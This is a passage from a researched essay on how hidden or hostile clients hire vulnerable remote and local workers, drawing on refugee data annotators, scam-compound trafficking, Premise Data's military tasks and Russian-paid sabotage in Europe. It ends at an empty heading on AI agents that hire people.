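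A worker who knows that the company rejects weapons projects may reasonably ask fewer questions. To an outsider this would look like indifference, but the worker has trusted somebody with better access to the facts. Whether that trust is justified depends on how much the company can find out. A client can describe its business honestly but incompletely, as the manager's description of the piloting firm shows, and it can reuse the labels after delivery. A hidden employer would have to get past an intermediary's vetting, which it would not face on an open platform. If it succeeded, a whole team would start work believing that somebody had already checked the client.

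### Work that refugees in Lebanon could not refuse

Roukaya Al Hammada, a Syrian refugee with a degree in medical laboratory technology, led a team of ten annotators in Lebanon for Humans in the Loop. For the Data Workers' Inquiry, she interviewed them about their work. Because she assigned their daily tasks, they had some reason not to criticize the job to her, which makes their complaints more convincing.

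In *If I Had Another Job, I Would Not Accept Data Annotation Tasks*, Al Hammada (2024) explains that Syrians registered with the UN refugee agency could get work permits only in agriculture, construction and cleaning. Her team included people with degrees in English literature, interior design and electrical engineering. They were delighted to find work that used their skills, but sometimes they got only one project every few months.

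One annotator earned €140 for sorting 10,000 images, enough for about ten days' food. Such projects usually lasted 7 to 14 days, at 4 to 7 hours a day. If this one was typical, the pay was between €1.43 and €5 an hour, so a slow worker would have earned well below the company's minimum. Some annotators spent $10 to $30 on a stable connection for projects that might pay only $40 to $150. When a client changed the instructions after delivery, annotators redid the work without pay.

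The annotators had no direct contact with clients. Some said they wanted it so they could get clear instructions and avoid unpaid corrections. Al Hammada's interviews do not show them asking what the images were for, which may reflect her focus on pay and mental health. The interviews do show that the annotators found it hard to refuse work. The interior designer accepted projects even when she was not free, because she did not know when the next one would come. Another annotator said that the team took badly paid projects "under duress". Under this pressure, they could hardly have turned down a project just because they could not identify the client.

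The workers in Sofia had somewhat better chances of finding other work than those in Lebanon, where the law barred Syrians from most jobs. Yamama Najjar, who had studied architecture in Aleppo, supervised satellite-image projects for Humans in the Loop and then found a customer support job in 2019. But finding another job in Bulgaria was still difficult, and others faced discrimination, including an Iraqi refugee whom employers rejected once they saw a foreign name.

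It also closed off most platforms. Appen and similar sites paid through services such as PayPal or Payoneer, which refugees in Lebanon could not use. One annotator signed up to Appen with the payment account of a friend in Iraq and earned $2 for each short audio recording he transcribed, but Appen would not release the money because the names did not match. To get him paid for the work he had already done, his friend acted as a human proxy, opening his own Appen account, redoing all the tasks and sending the earnings by Western Union.

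Humans in the Loop avoided this problem by paying a partner organisation in Lebanon, which sent workers their money through its bank. The workers did not need a valid residence permit to collect the money, though they sometimes waited two months for it.

### Electricity, internet and sanctions inside Syria

Data workers in Syria faced harder conditions than those in Lebanon. Yasser Alrayes, a data annotator with a degree in computer engineering, writes in *From Energy Crises to Earnings Cuts* that they had almost no electricity and no stable internet connection. Some places in Damascus offered both for $0.50 to $1.50 an hour, but labelling images paid roughly the same, so a worker could have nothing left after paying for them.

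Alrayes does not name the employers. The rates he gives are well below the minimum that Humans in the Loop promised, even allowing for heavy deductions, so they probably reflect worse jobs or a lot of unpaid time. He describes plenty of unpaid time. Qualifying tests could take days. A worker called Moiad agreed to five hours a day, regularly worked longer and was paid for five. If a client rejected a batch, the whole team lost money.

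Workers usually compared their likely costs and earnings before they accepted a project. Hind checked the terms of a self-driving car project, then worked on it eight hours a day for a month, including weekends. The employer then changed the pay, and she received less than she had spent on electricity and internet.

Sanctions made matters worse by making it difficult to transfer wages into Syria, and the transfers cost workers part of their pay. Alrayes adds that contracts were of little use to people living there, and that international organisations could not step in to protect them. Sanctions also prevented the Fairwork researchers from paying some participants in their study, including people in Syria. If a university project with a budget and a list of names could not get a small fee to a Syrian worker, an ordinary client would have struggled too.

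Roia's centres solved part of the problem by providing power and computers, and Humans in the Loop's *Partners* page describes a dedicated annotation hub in Azaz, in Aleppo province. But the centres could not create demand, and the war had left far more people wanting this work than the company could employ. Its *Impact Report 2021* counts 394 active Roia annotators in Syria and Turkey. By 2025 there were 82. Partners in Syria and Iraq had already been asking for more projects, according to the *Impact Report 2022*, so a shortage of willing workers is unlikely to explain the fall.

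It had also kept many others from qualifying. In Hackl's *Refugee work in the digital economy*, a collection from a 2019 workshop, Meredith Byrne writes that platform work requires digital literacy and often English, so it may not suit the most vulnerable refugees. When Humans in the Loop started, it considered opening a coding school, but found that many of the people it hoped to help lacked basic skills and could not afford a long period of study.

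### After the fall of Assad

Bashar al-Assad's government fell on 8 December 2024. UNHCR's *Annual Results Report 2025 Syrian Arab Republic* (2026) reports that a transitional government took office in March 2025 and faced a dire economy, while growing numbers of refugees were willing to return. A Syrian annotator who returned from Lebanon would no longer face the limits on refugees' work and bank accounts, but might have to pay for electricity by the hour.

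The financial barriers have started to ease. Several Western countries lifted sanctions after Assad's fall, and in August 2026 the United States removed Syria from its list of state sponsors of terrorism. The Times of Israel's *Visa, Mastercard process first international card payments in Syria* (2026) reports that within days of the US decision, both companies processed their first international transactions there in more than a decade.

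The successful card payment was a good sign for the café, and Visa presented its test partly as a convenience for international visitors. A data worker, however, needs to move money from a foreign platform into an account that he or she can use in Syria. The new banking links might eventually help with wages too, but the card payment does not show that Appen can pay an annotator in Aleppo. Power cuts can also still shut down the annotator's computer.

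The war created this workforce by driving educated people out of their professions and, in many cases, their country. It also kept the workforce small, because people who desperately need remote work can't always get it. Even in 2021, Roia had only a few hundred annotators, compared with Schmidt's estimate of 200,000 Venezuelans on open platforms. These figures count different things, and Syrians also work for other employers, but the gap is large enough to suggest that access to electricity and payment matters a great deal.

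Recovery could therefore make Syrians easier to hire before it reduces their poverty much. If foreign platforms can pay them directly, they will have more choice and may keep more of their earnings. They will also be able to work for requesters that no manager in Sofia has looked up.

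## Workers lured into scam compounds

In South-East Asia, criminal gangs advertise ordinary jobs abroad and take the people who accept to scam compounds, guarded sites where workers, many of them trafficked, have to defraud strangers online. Some of these workers come from collapsed economies, and hardship may have made them less careful about whom they work for. But the recruiters also go to great lengths to fool applicants who do check.

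*A Wicked Problem* (2026), a report by the UN Human Rights Office (OHCHR), gives the fullest account of how recruiters lure workers into scam compounds. A recruiter typically advertises in a job group on Facebook or another social network, then moves the conversation to a messaging app. The advertised jobs range from programming and interpreting to restaurant work and driving. Applicants may have to go through several interviews, take an English or typing test and send official documents. The recruiter often arranges the flight and suggests a tourist visa because it is cheaper and quicker, and sometimes falsely promises to convert it into a work permit later.

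Victims told OHCHR that they saw a written contract only after entering the compound. One Bangladeshi man had to sign up for 18 months, promise to make $200,000 in profit and accept heavy punishments for breaking the rules. Most victims had their passports taken. Managers set scamming targets and torture people who miss them, while deductions and living costs put them in debt. One man had to pay over $3,000 before he could leave.

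### Deception, coercion and knowing the job

Many people in the compounds were deceived when they accepted the job and coerced when they tried to refuse or leave. According to OHCHR, recruiters deceived most of the workforce about the work, the conditions or both. OHCHR has also received reports of abductions, which suggest that a few people never accepted a job at all.

Others knew they would be running scams. One man from Myanmar was unemployed and in hiding after joining the civil disobedience movement against the military. He took a job in Shwe Kokko, a centre of online crime, even after learning what it was, because he saw no other option. A survivor told OHCHR that some people had come knowingly because they desperately needed the money. Someone else went in voluntarily, hoping to rescue a relative. Most of those who expected to commit fraud did not expect captivity and severe violence.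 Under international law they can still be trafficking victims, because consent is irrelevant where a recruiter has used deception, force or abuse of a vulnerable position.

Very few of these cases clearly show hardship reducing scrutiny. A deceived applicant may have checked carefully and received false answers, and an abducted person had nothing to check. The man in Shwe Kokko knew what the job was when he took it, because his alternative was to stay in hiding with no income. A case would support the claim about scrutiny only if the person could have discovered the fraud with reasonable effort but checked less because of hardship.

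### What OHCHR asked survivors

OHCHR remotely interviewed 19 victims from ten countries, including Sri Lanka, Syria and Zimbabwe, between July and September 2025. Twelve were men, four were women and three were LGBTIQ+ people, and all but two had entered the compounds in 2023 or later. With behavioural scientists at Monash University, OHCHR also surveyed 19 survivors, presumably the same people, about their recruitment and what happened after their release. It also used 15 written or documented statements, published testimony from 30 more survivors, and interviews with 14 officials, academics, rescuers and other informants.

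The testimony is detailed, but the survey's percentages are unreliable. The 19 survivors were not a random sample, and even with a random sample of that size, a result of 74 per cent would be compatible with a true figure anywhere from about half to nearly nine tenths. Everyone surveyed had ended up in a compound, so the survey can't show how they differed from people who turned down similar offers. Some survivors have also faced criminal charges at home, which gives them a reason to play down anything they knew beforehand.

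Of the 19 survivors in the survey, 37 per cent said that someone they knew and trusted had recruited them, and another 37 per cent first heard of the job through someone they trusted. These two groups make up the "nearly three-quarters" figure, or 14 people. Fifteen of the 19 survivors (79 per cent) had not known that scam compounds existed.

Sources use the figure of nearly three-quarters to describe different things. In UNOG's *UN Human Rights' Jeremy Laurence and Pia Oberoi on abuses*, which covers the report's launch, a spokesperson says that nearly three-quarters of scam operations are in the Mekong region. OHCHR attributes that figure to INTERPOL, but INTERPOL's own press release (2025) gives 74 per cent as the share of trafficking victims taken to South-East Asia.

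### How many people, and which skills

The International Organization for Migration (IOM), a UN agency that helps victims return home, has broader but rougher numbers. Its director general, Amy Pope, told reporters in July 2026 that victims came from more than 80 countries and that around 300,000 people worked in South-East Asia's compounds. She said not all of them were trafficking victims, but a significant portion were there against their will (UN Information Service, 2026).

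DVB's *UN says human trafficking into Asian scam centres is surging* (2026) gives the 300,000 figure as a maximum, while Shelton's *UN says online scam center trafficking is skyrocketing* (2026) describes all 300,000 as exploited and abused. OHCHR uses the figure as a minimum for the whole workforce. It is best read as a rough estimate of how many people work in the compounds, and it does not reliably separate captives from willing staff.

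IOM's caseload is much smaller. UN News' *Forced online scams* (2026) reports that IOM helped more than 3,500 victims from 39 countries between 2022 and 2025, mostly from Indonesia, India, Sri Lanka, Ethiopia, Kenya and Bangladesh. IOM's cases in South-East Asia rose from 296 in 2022 to 978 in 2023, according to an earlier IOM count in The Star's *Doing more for trafficked scam victims* (2025). The trend is clear enough, but these counts also depend on whom the authorities identify and whom IOM can reach.

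Sri Lanka has far fewer people than India or Indonesia, so its place on the list fits the idea that economic collapse leads to more people being recruited. But India and Indonesia had no comparable collapse, and OHCHR's list of victims' home countries includes Japan and Singapore, which are both wealthy.

In the Associated Press' *Criminal gangs increasingly lure victims to work in online scam centers* (2026), Pope also says that the people recruiters look for "often speak English very well" and often have degrees. The gangs want these skills because many of their scams target older people, including in the United States, Australia and New Zealand.

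It is less certain that educated English speakers make up a growing share of recruits. Pope gave no figures on this, and OHCHR describes recruitment spreading beyond the highly educated people whom earlier reports emphasised. In OHCHR's survey, 58 per cent of survivors had a graduate degree and 5 per cent had only primary education. One expert told OHCHR that many survivors they had met did not know how to use a phone. Both accounts could be right, since a growing industry can recruit more graduates and more people without degrees.

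### Sri Lankans after the 2022 crisis

In early 2022, Sri Lankans were queuing for days to buy fuel. That June, a 26-year-old IT graduate saw a newspaper advert for a software engineer at a start-up in Thailand. Sandran calls him Wasantha in *Economic hardship triggers trafficking of Sri Lankans*. He earned about $140 a month at a local firm, but his family needed nearly three times as much. The job in Thailand offered $2,500.

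Wasantha did not hesitate, according to Sandran. The agent wanted 800,000 rupees, about 19 months of Wasantha's salary, and said there was huge demand for the job. Wasantha pawned some of his mother's jewellery to raise the money. In December he travelled through Dubai to Thailand, then by van and boat to Myawaddy, a Myanmar town on the Thai border. There his captors made him pose as a woman online and lure people into buying cryptocurrency from the scammers. After a year they sold him to another company for $8,000. He returned home in April 2024.

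Wasantha fits the claim about scrutiny better than most victims do. He had several months between paying the agent and leaving, and he gives no sign in his account that he used them to investigate the start-up. But a search might not have helped him much, because the industry was still little known in 2022. OHCHR published its first briefing paper on it more than a year after he answered the advert.

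Another Sri Lankan, a 43-year-old tourism worker, left the same year for a sales job in Thailand. The Daily Mirror's *Crisis Hit Sri Lankans End Up In Foreign Cyber Slavery* calls him Nisthana Coorey. A friend had introduced him to the agent, who asked him to record a video in English and provided a plane ticket. On the long drive from Bangkok, Coorey asked why a tourism job was so far from the city. The contact giving directions over WhatsApp ignored the question.

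Damith Aluge, who helped free Sri Lankans in Laos for his country's honorary consulate, told the newspaper that almost all of them travelled on tourist visas and knew this was illegal. He said they went anyway because of financial trouble, and that some were willing to keep working in the compounds if they were paid. This is one official's impression, but it suggests that hardship can lead people to disregard a warning sign they have noticed. They may not have seen the illegality as a sign of fraud, since many migrants in the region use informal routes to reach ordinary jobs.

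The official counts of Sri Lankan victims are small and probably overlap. Sri Lanka's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2025) said in February that Thailand had helped 58 people return from compounds around Myawaddy since 2023, and that 18 remained. The 58 probably include the people in IOM's *20 Sri Lankan migrants trafficked to Myanmar for cyber scamming repatriated* (2024), whose recruiters had offered them jobs in IT and customer service.

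Another 14 Sri Lankans were due home in March, according to The Mainstream's *Cybercrime Center rescues Sri Lankans who were trafficked in Myanmar* (2025). The foreign ministry announced 15 more returns in May, in *15 Sri Lankans Rescued and Repatriated from Cybercrime Centres in Myawaddy, Myanmar* (2025). The embassy in Bangkok reported another 25 in December, in *Sri Lanka repatriates 25 Sri Lankans rescued from cybercrime centers in Myawaddy* (2025).

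If the announcements don't overlap, at least 112 people returned from the Myawaddy area in three years, 54 of them after February 2025, when the ministry believed only 18 were left. Either its count was much too low or the gangs kept finding new recruits. The second is at least partly true, because Ada Derana's *Another 11 Sri Lankans trafficked to Myanmar cybercrime centres* (2025) reports a new group that August.

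Some recruits had already left Sri Lanka. *NAHTTF issues a warning on the trafficking of Sri Lankans* (2024), a notice from the country's Ministry of Defence, describes traffickers sending groups from the United Arab Emirates to Myanmar. Scam operations have also begun to move to Sri Lanka. Police there arrested more than 1,000 foreigners for alleged cybercrime in the first months of 2026, compared with 430 in all of 2024, according to AFP's *Crackdown in Southeast Asia pushes scam networks to Sri Lanka* (2026). Officials had not identified any foreigners trafficked to the island.

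### Desperation, trust and ignorance

Many recruits have a degree, good English or a family with something to pawn. Desperation alone probably doesn't explain their recruitment, since it would mostly draw the poorest people. Economic collapse can still help explain why these recruits accept, because it can make even an ordinary foreign salary worth a large fee and a long journey.

The survey offers some support for this. Of the 19 survivors, 47 per cent had been unemployed or working part-time, and 74 per cent had been actively looking for something better. For 68 per cent, the promised pay was a very important factor or the most important one. Interviewees spoke of family debts, school fees and medical bills. A woman from the Philippines had applied for more than 100 jobs by the time she heard from a scam operation, which replied immediately.

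But some recruits already had reasonable jobs. A recruiter promised a Bangladeshi textile factory engineer more than five times his salary to work as a computer operator, and pressed him to resign. His family mortgaged their farm and pond and took out a bank loan to pay a $3,000 fee. He then felt that he had to go. OHCHR lists the sunk cost effect, the tendency to continue with something because of what one has already invested, among the biases relevant to recruitment. But his decision may not have been biased, because the recruiter had already left him with a debt and no job, which made staying home a worse option than before.

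OHCHR also reports that criminals use AI models to search social media for people who show signs of financial or employment trouble. This suggests that some hidden employers deliberately target people in hardship. They may expect these people to ask fewer questions or to be more likely to reply.

Trust better explains why people believed a particular offer. Two people who made some effort to check a job got what looked like confirmation from friends. A Thai woman's partner forwarded her an advert for a restaurant job. She asked a friend who worked in Cambodia about the recruitment process, and the friend said it resembled her own. A man from India had a video call with a friend of five years, who showed him the office where the friend supposedly worked.

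A friend who recommends a job may be a captive in a compound. One Vietnamese survivor heard that he could earn $300 to $500 for each person he brought in, and another had to recruit two replacements before he could leave.

These stories are stronger evidence for the role of trust than the 74 per cent figure. People in Asia normally find work abroad through personal contacts. In a trade union study cited by OHCHR, 78 per cent of migrants from Bangladesh first heard of their job through an informal agent in their home area. If most people find legitimate jobs this way too, a high share among trafficking victims does not show that trust made them more vulnerable. Trust in a contact was not always necessary either, since about a quarter of the survivors found their job by searching social media.

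Ignorance of the danger must be part of the explanation, since hardly anyone would knowingly pay a fee for a job where they would be confined and beaten. But survivors who knew something about the compounds often thought the danger did not apply to them. A Vietnamese man had heard rumours but believed the compounds existed only abroad, and his job was in Vietnam. A Chinese woman applying for a passport signed official warnings about trafficking without reading them.

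OHCHR organises these influences using the COM-B framework, in which a person's behaviour depends on capability (knowledge and skills), opportunity (outside circumstances) and motivation (including habit and emotion as well as deliberate choice). Familiar jobs and professional-looking interviews made applicants feel capable of judging and doing the work. Unemployment and trusted contacts created the opportunity, and employees who seemed content motivated applicants.

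The framework is useful for finding places to intervene, but it cannot show which influence matters most, because almost anything that affects a decision fits one of its categories. The testimony suggests that economic pressure made people look for work, while trust and ignorance made the scam offer seem safe. It gives much less support to the idea that pressure stopped them from checking the offer. The most direct statement of that idea is IOM's account of a multilingual graduate who sought work after job losses in Dubai "without considering the potential risks", but those words appear to be IOM's rather than his.

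### Why OHCHR doubts that warnings are enough

Pope advises job seekers to ask for an employer's phone number and address, and to be wary of travelling on a tourist visa. OHCHR argues that such information is not enough by itself, because economic pressures and cognitive biases "consistently override awareness barriers". Someone who needs the job may dismiss a warning as meant for other people, or avoid information that is likely to be unpleasant. Experts also told OHCHR that gangs now adjust the salaries they promise to suit the job, because unrealistic ones make people suspicious.

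The survey supports this argument only weakly. Fifteen of the 19 survivors had not known that compounds existed, so their cases don't show whether knowing would have made a difference. The evidence that people ignore warnings comes from the few who had heard something and from experts who work with survivors. Experiments that give job seekers information about risks can test the argument more directly.

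It is also unclear whether warnings worked in Sri Lanka. Ada Derana's *NAHTTF issues urgent warning on cyber scam centers and human trafficking* (2024) describes an official alert about traffickers who offered young IT professionals jobs in Thailand and took them to Dubai for supposed interviews. People were still ending up in the compounds nearly a year later, but this does not prove that the alerts failed, because nobody counts those who hear a warning and stay at home.

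Checking that a recruitment agency is licensed does not always protect applicants, because OHCHR found that licensed agencies have been complicit in some cases. OHCHR wants governments to oversee recruiters more closely and open more safe routes for labour migration, and wants social media companies to verify job adverts. It still considers warnings useful if they are specific and come from people the audience trusts, such as survivors or local health workers.

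### What captivity changes

A Venezuelan annotator who distrusted a client could stop working and lose the day's pay. A worker in a scam compound may be beaten for trying to leave, so staying does not show that they are willing to work for an unknown employer. Wasantha soon learned exactly what his captors were doing, but he kept working because refusing could mean beatings, electric shocks or hours in a dark room. Investigating his employer further would not have freed him at that point. The number of people in the compounds, 300,000, therefore does not indicate how many would do similar work from home.

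The decision to accept the job is easier to compare with remote work, although someone about to borrow money and move abroad has much more reason to check an employer than someone about to label a photograph for five cents. If people miss a fraud when so much depends on it, they may well miss one in a small online task. But remote workers can also reasonably skip the checks, because they can stop at any time.

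The compounds also obtain people's identities by force. Gangs made some victims open bank accounts, or hand over the details of existing ones, to use for moving stolen money. These victims became human proxies without agreeing to it. One Thai woman faced criminal charges over activity on her accounts even after her rescue, and banks can permanently bar such victims.

After release, survivors often have more debt than before, and 70 per cent of those in OHCHR's survey wanted to migrate again. A Bangladeshi survivor told OHCHR that a Ugandan man who had worked with him in the compound was homeless and unemployed after returning home. The man had considered going back to the compound because he could at least get food and make some money there.

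## Physical errands for clients the worker never meets

Hidden clients can also pay for physical errands by people who, unlike workers in scam compounds, are not held by force. The American company Premise Data paid smartphone users around the world to photograph and count things, sometimes for military clients. In Europe, people have taken money from strangers online for arson, surveillance and sabotage that prosecutors and security services attribute to Russia. These clients were all human, but an AI system without a body would have to hire people remotely in much the same way to get physical tasks done.

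### What Premise told its users

Premise started in San Francisco in 2013, collecting prices and other local data for development organisations. Its users, whom it calls contributors, pick tasks in an app and earn a small payment for answering a survey or taking a photograph. By 2019 the company said it had 600,000 contributors in 43 countries, including Iraq, Afghanistan, Syria and Yemen.

In June 2021 the Wall Street Journal reported that Premise had also been selling this workforce's services to the US military. Federal records showed at least $5 million in military work since 2017. According to Gizmodo, that included $1.4 million for a reconnaissance programme that the Air Force would describe only as machine learning work. Premise said that about half its clients were private businesses and that 90 per cent of its work was surveys. Military work may well have been a small part of the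 business, but contributors could not tell which tasks were for the military.

The Journal obtained a presentation that Premise prepared in 2019 for a US special operations task force in Afghanistan. In it, Premise said tasks should "safeguard true intent", so contributors would not necessarily know that they were working for a government. Another company document described "proxy activities", such as counting bus stops, that would get contributors to move around while the app gathered other data in the background. A contributor could not work out what the client wanted from such a task, because the client did not care about the bus stops. Premise told the newspaper that the presentation covered only potential capabilities. The documents are good evidence of what the company offered, but not of what contributors in Afghanistan did.

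Premise (2021) objected to the newspaper's word "unwitting". It said it told contributors upfront that it would pay for their data, own it and market it, and that market research companies rarely name the end customer, to avoid bias. Its privacy policy disclosed that some clients might be governments. A contributor could therefore know that a client, possibly a government, would buy a photograph, but not which government or which photograph. Avoiding bias is a good reason to hide the client from someone answering an opinion survey, but not from someone photographing a cash machine, because knowing the client would not change how the machine looks.

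Contributors in Afghanistan typically earned about 25 cents a task, and the Premise app offered about five tasks a day. One contributor turned down several tasks that involved photographing Shiite mosques in a part of western Kabul where many of the Hazara minority live, because he suspected spying. Explosions aimed at a girls' school had killed at least 50 people in the neighbourhood that May. Premise said that photographing the outside of religious buildings was a standard task around the world and that it advised contributors to do only work they were comfortable with.

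His refusal counts against the idea that people in poor and dangerous places will photograph anything for 25 cents. But he gave up very little by refusing, and he was reacting to the subject and location, since he had no client's name to look up. Contributors in Yemen also seem to have judged a job by its dangers. Premise says they left a task assessing damaged buildings undone, and that it halted the task when they explained that the area was unsafe. The client was a respectable one, UN-Habitat, the United Nations agency for towns and housing. The same caution might not have protected the contributors from a dangerous client who offered a dull task.

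### The dispute over Ukraine

Even a dull task can put the worker in danger. In 2019 Premise asked Ukrainians to photograph fields and farms around Odesa and Kyiv, and armed soldiers chased one contributor away from a field beside a military checkpoint. Premise said it deleted the task as soon as it learned about the checkpoint. Slashdot's *Gig App Gathering Data for US Military, Others Prompts Safety Concerns*, which reproduces part of a later Wall Street Journal report, says the photographs were for Descartes Labs, a government contractor testing how well its software could tell crops such as barley and wheat apart in satellite images. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, was funding the work, so a contributor who identified Descartes would still have had to find out who was funding it.

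When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, a leader in Ukraine's military claimed that Russia was using the Premise app to collect data about targets, NBC Bay Area reported, and the company suspended its work in the country. People had been sharing screenshots of Russian-language Premise tasks that offered small sums for photographs of local sites. Premise (2022) called the allegation "unequivocally false". It said that its own staff created and vetted every task, that each customer had to sign a contract, and that it could trace every task in Ukraine to a paying customer or to its own data gathering.

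Premise also said in a press release that a law enforcement body had investigated and cleared it by 27 February, two days after the suspension. Google restored the app to its store on 1 March, and Premise announced that it would restart in Ukraine the next day. The accusation looks unfounded, though most of the evidence against it comes from Premise.

The mistake was still understandable. The tasks covered road closures, health facilities and food supplies, and Premise said they were virtually the same as its tasks in Nigeria. An aid agency could use the answers to plan deliveries, but so could an invading army to plan an attack. Premise described its customers in Ukraine as humanitarian organisations without naming them, so contributors had to take its word. IAPP's *Data collection through mobile app raises safety concerns* (2022) reports the chief executive's reply that contributors gathered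 publicly accessible data and that Premise disclosed that the data might be sold. That reply would not have helped a worried contributor in Kyiv, because an enemy could use even a public list of open hospitals.

Premise knew who its customers were. If Premise was telling the truth, a Russian agency would have had to deceive the company's staff before any contributor saw a task. A marketplace that lets anyone post a task, including the photography jobs that AI agents now offer, may have no staff whom a client would need to deceive.

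### Who takes sabotage jobs

People paid to photograph a field can easily believe the job is innocent. Strangers have also found people in Europe willing to set fire to a restaurant, though anyone who does that knows it is a crime, whoever is paying.

The fullest public count comes from the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism, a research institute in The Hague, and the think tank GLOBSEC. Their *More of the Same. Russia's Crime-Terror Nexus* (2026) lists 151 incidents and 172 perpetrators between February 2022 and February 2026. Associated Press reporters counted 145 incidents by late 2025 in *Russia is trying to overwhelm Europe with its sabotage campaign*. The two totals are not fully independent, because both depend largely on officials linking an incident to Russia or its allies. A spokesman for Vladimir Putin denied that Russia was connected to the campaign.

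Governments on NATO's eastern flank blame Russia faster and more explicitly than many in Western Europe, according to *Responding to Russian Sabotage Financing*, a report from the British defence think tank RUSI. Poland has the most incidents in ICCT's data, with 31, and part of its lead may reflect this difference.

ICCT gives figures for some characteristics of the 172 people but not for others. The groups below overlap.

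| Characteristic | Number of people | Share of 172 |
|---|---|---|
| Under 18 | 11 | 6% |
| Aged 18 to 21 | 14 | 8% |
| Criminal record | 44 | 26% |
| Clear pro-Kremlin views | 26 | 15% |
| Did not live in the targeted country | about half | about 50% |
| Refugees | no figure | no figure |
| In debt | no figure | no figure |

ICCT's largest group consists of people with roots in former Soviet states, most commonly Ukrainians, many of whom had fled the war. Most of this group were in their thirties to fifties and in precarious circumstances, often unemployed, in debt or in blue-collar jobs. Many of the youngest recruits were also vulnerable, including Ukrainian refugees who had arrived without their parents and had no steady income. ICCT gives no figures for how many recruits were refugees or in debt. Schuurman (2026), in *Mapping Russia’s covert low-level agent networks in Europe*, studied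 145 people, typically in their mid-thirties. Ukrainians, Russians, Moldovans and Bulgarians were significantly overrepresented.

This pattern is consistent with hardship making people easier to hire, but other explanations also fit. Russia has a political reason to choose Ukrainians. Sky News, citing the RUSI study, reports that sabotage that looks like the work of individual Ukrainians could turn Europeans against them and weaken support for Kyiv. Personal ties also mattered, as they did in the scam compounds. Some refugees from occupied areas heard from a pre-war acquaintance who now worked for Russian military intelligence, and friends played a crucial role in recruiting young people.

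Like the survey of scam-compound survivors, these datasets have no comparison group, so they do not show whether debt was more common among recruits than among other Ukrainian refugees.

Some of the vulnerability had little to do with economic collapse. Slidstvo.Info reported that Ukraine's security services, which have dealt with similar attacks inside the country, told journalists that the people involved included minors and people with drug or alcohol addictions. Hidden or hostile employers also find help in rich countries. Dylan Earl's group, which burned down a London warehouse storing military equipment for Ukraine, approached Russian intelligence on its own initiative. Americans have also hosted computers for North Korean IT workers.

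### What they earned and what they knew

Euractiv's *How money drives Russia’s sabotage campaign in Europe* (2026) states, "Money, not ideology, recruits disposable agents." Almost everyone in ICCT's data acted at least partly for money, and all but one of the people with pro-Kremlin views accepted payment.

The payments were often small. RUSI's researchers found that they ranged from a few dollars for simple vandalism to $10,000 for serious crimes such as murder, according to Babel, a Ukrainian news site. One of the researchers calls sabotage "surprisingly cheap" in The Sun's *£10 for graffiti & £7,000 for MURDER* (2026). Most people who travelled to another country for an attack received only a few hundred euros. Committed supporters of Russia often received several thousand, which ICCT attributes to their willingness to carry out more sophisticated attacks.

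Babel also reports that recruiters often offer Ukrainians only about a tenth of what recruits in Western Europe receive. Worse alternatives for earning money would explain this, but the gap could also reflect differences in the jobs or in where people do them, so it does not show how much hardship alone lowers the pay. Some recruits were never paid, and saboteurs have little recourse when that happens.

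These people varied in how much they knew about their client. ICCT found that 25 of the 26 people with pro-Kremlin views knew they were working for Russian intelligence. Young recruits often did not know, but ICCT gives no number for them or for the whole sample. Recruits who think they know the client may also be wrong, since some Russian-backed online groups offering money for attacks on British mosques posed as home-grown far-right extremists.

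RUSI's researchers go further and say that some Ukrainians were "unaware of the true nature of their tasks". That is plausible for someone who carried a parcel or photographed a railway station, but much less so for an arsonist. Others seem to have worked it out too late. Victor Gherus, one of the foreigners whom Ukrainian courts have convicted on sabotage-related charges, told Slidstvo.Info about the moment he realised "something wasn't right". Like the scam-compound survivors who faced charges, he had a reason to play down what he knew.

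Hiding the client can matter even to someone willing to commit a crime. A Ukrainian refugee might paint graffiti for €50 but refuse if they knew Russia was paying. The published findings rarely cover whether recruits tried to find out who was paying, and a false name or an anonymous account might have stopped anyone who tried from succeeding.

ICCT found that these people often began with simple tasks for very little money, and that both the tasks and the pay grew, in some cases ending in major arson or bombings. Someone who checked the client carefully at the start might therefore have found nothing alarming about the work.

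### Failures and arrests

Hired strangers often do the job badly. In January 2025, a Moldovan man on his first visit to Estonia smashed the window of a Ukrainian restaurant, threw in a can of petrol and lit it. A video shows him running away with his arm on fire. Police caught him and his accomplice in Italy. In Lithuania, a Russian and a Belarusian who had travelled from Spain tried to burn equipment at a company supplying Ukraine's army, but could not ignite it. Most of the known sabotage has done very little damage, according to the Associated Press.

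Failure may not bother Russia much. European officials told the news agency that the campaign costs Russia next to nothing, and that even a foiled plot helps Moscow by using up investigators' time. One intelligence chief said their service now spent as much time on Russian interference as on terrorism. A client that needed a particular machine repaired or document signed would get much less out of workers like these.

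Many recruits are arrested, although it is impossible to say what share. Poland's internal security agency reported 62 arrests in its espionage investigations over two years, according to the Associated Press's *Poland warns Russia is moving from low-cost recruits to professional sabotage cells* (2026). The agency opened 69 such investigations in 2024 and 2025, as many as in the previous 33 years. These figures cover all espionage, including some for Belarus and China, so they are not a count of captured saboteurs.

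Arrests can also take a long time. In Latvia, saboteurs attacked a company involved in a defence project in autumn 2023, but the authorities did not detain three of the suspects until spring 2025. Other saboteurs get away, like the men who blew up a railway line in eastern Poland in November 2025 and left for Belarus immediately afterwards. In Germany, the authorities recorded 320 suspected sabotage attempts in 2025 and rarely identified the perpetrators. Some of those incidents may have had nothing to do with Russia, but nobody can know how many until investigators identify who was responsible.

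The datasets contain only people whom somebody has identified, which affects other figures besides the arrest rate. ICCT reports that about 90 per cent of its perpetrators worked with at least one other person. That share may be high partly because one arrest in a group leads investigators to the rest, while someone working alone is harder to find. People with criminal records may also be overrepresented, since the police already know them. People who travel for an attack and leave at once may be underrepresented because they are harder to catch.

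ICCT's totals average only slightly more than one perpetrator per incident, even though nearly everyone worked in a group. Repeat offenders explain some of the gap, but other participants have probably never been named.

The Moscow Times' *Dismissing Russian Agents as ‘Disposable’ Misses How Espionage Works* (2026) objects that the popular term "disposable agents" draws attention to those who get caught and away from those who go on to harder assignments. Soviet intelligence recruited low-level people in the hope that some would develop, and a few did. Masaji Shii, a Japanese prisoner of war, went home as a Soviet agent and later got a job as a linguist with US Army counterintelligence.

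Schuurman's findings support part of this argument. More than a third of the people he studied took part in several operations, and over a quarter were active in more than one country. But this does not prove that clients planned long careers for them, since it may be easier to go back to someone who has already said yes.

Russia also seems to have changed whom it hires. The Polish agency says that in 2023 Russian services relied mainly on people recruited online for a single job. In 2024 and 2025 they relied more on cells drawn from organised crime, and they prefer former soldiers, police officers and mercenaries. The change fits the idea that amateurs are good enough for graffiti but not for complex attacks, although the agency may also have become better at spotting professionals. One of the men behind the railway explosion had reportedly worked with Russian intelligence for some time.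 He had taken part in a failed attack on a factory in Ukraine before he was hired for the railway job.

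## AI agents that hire people

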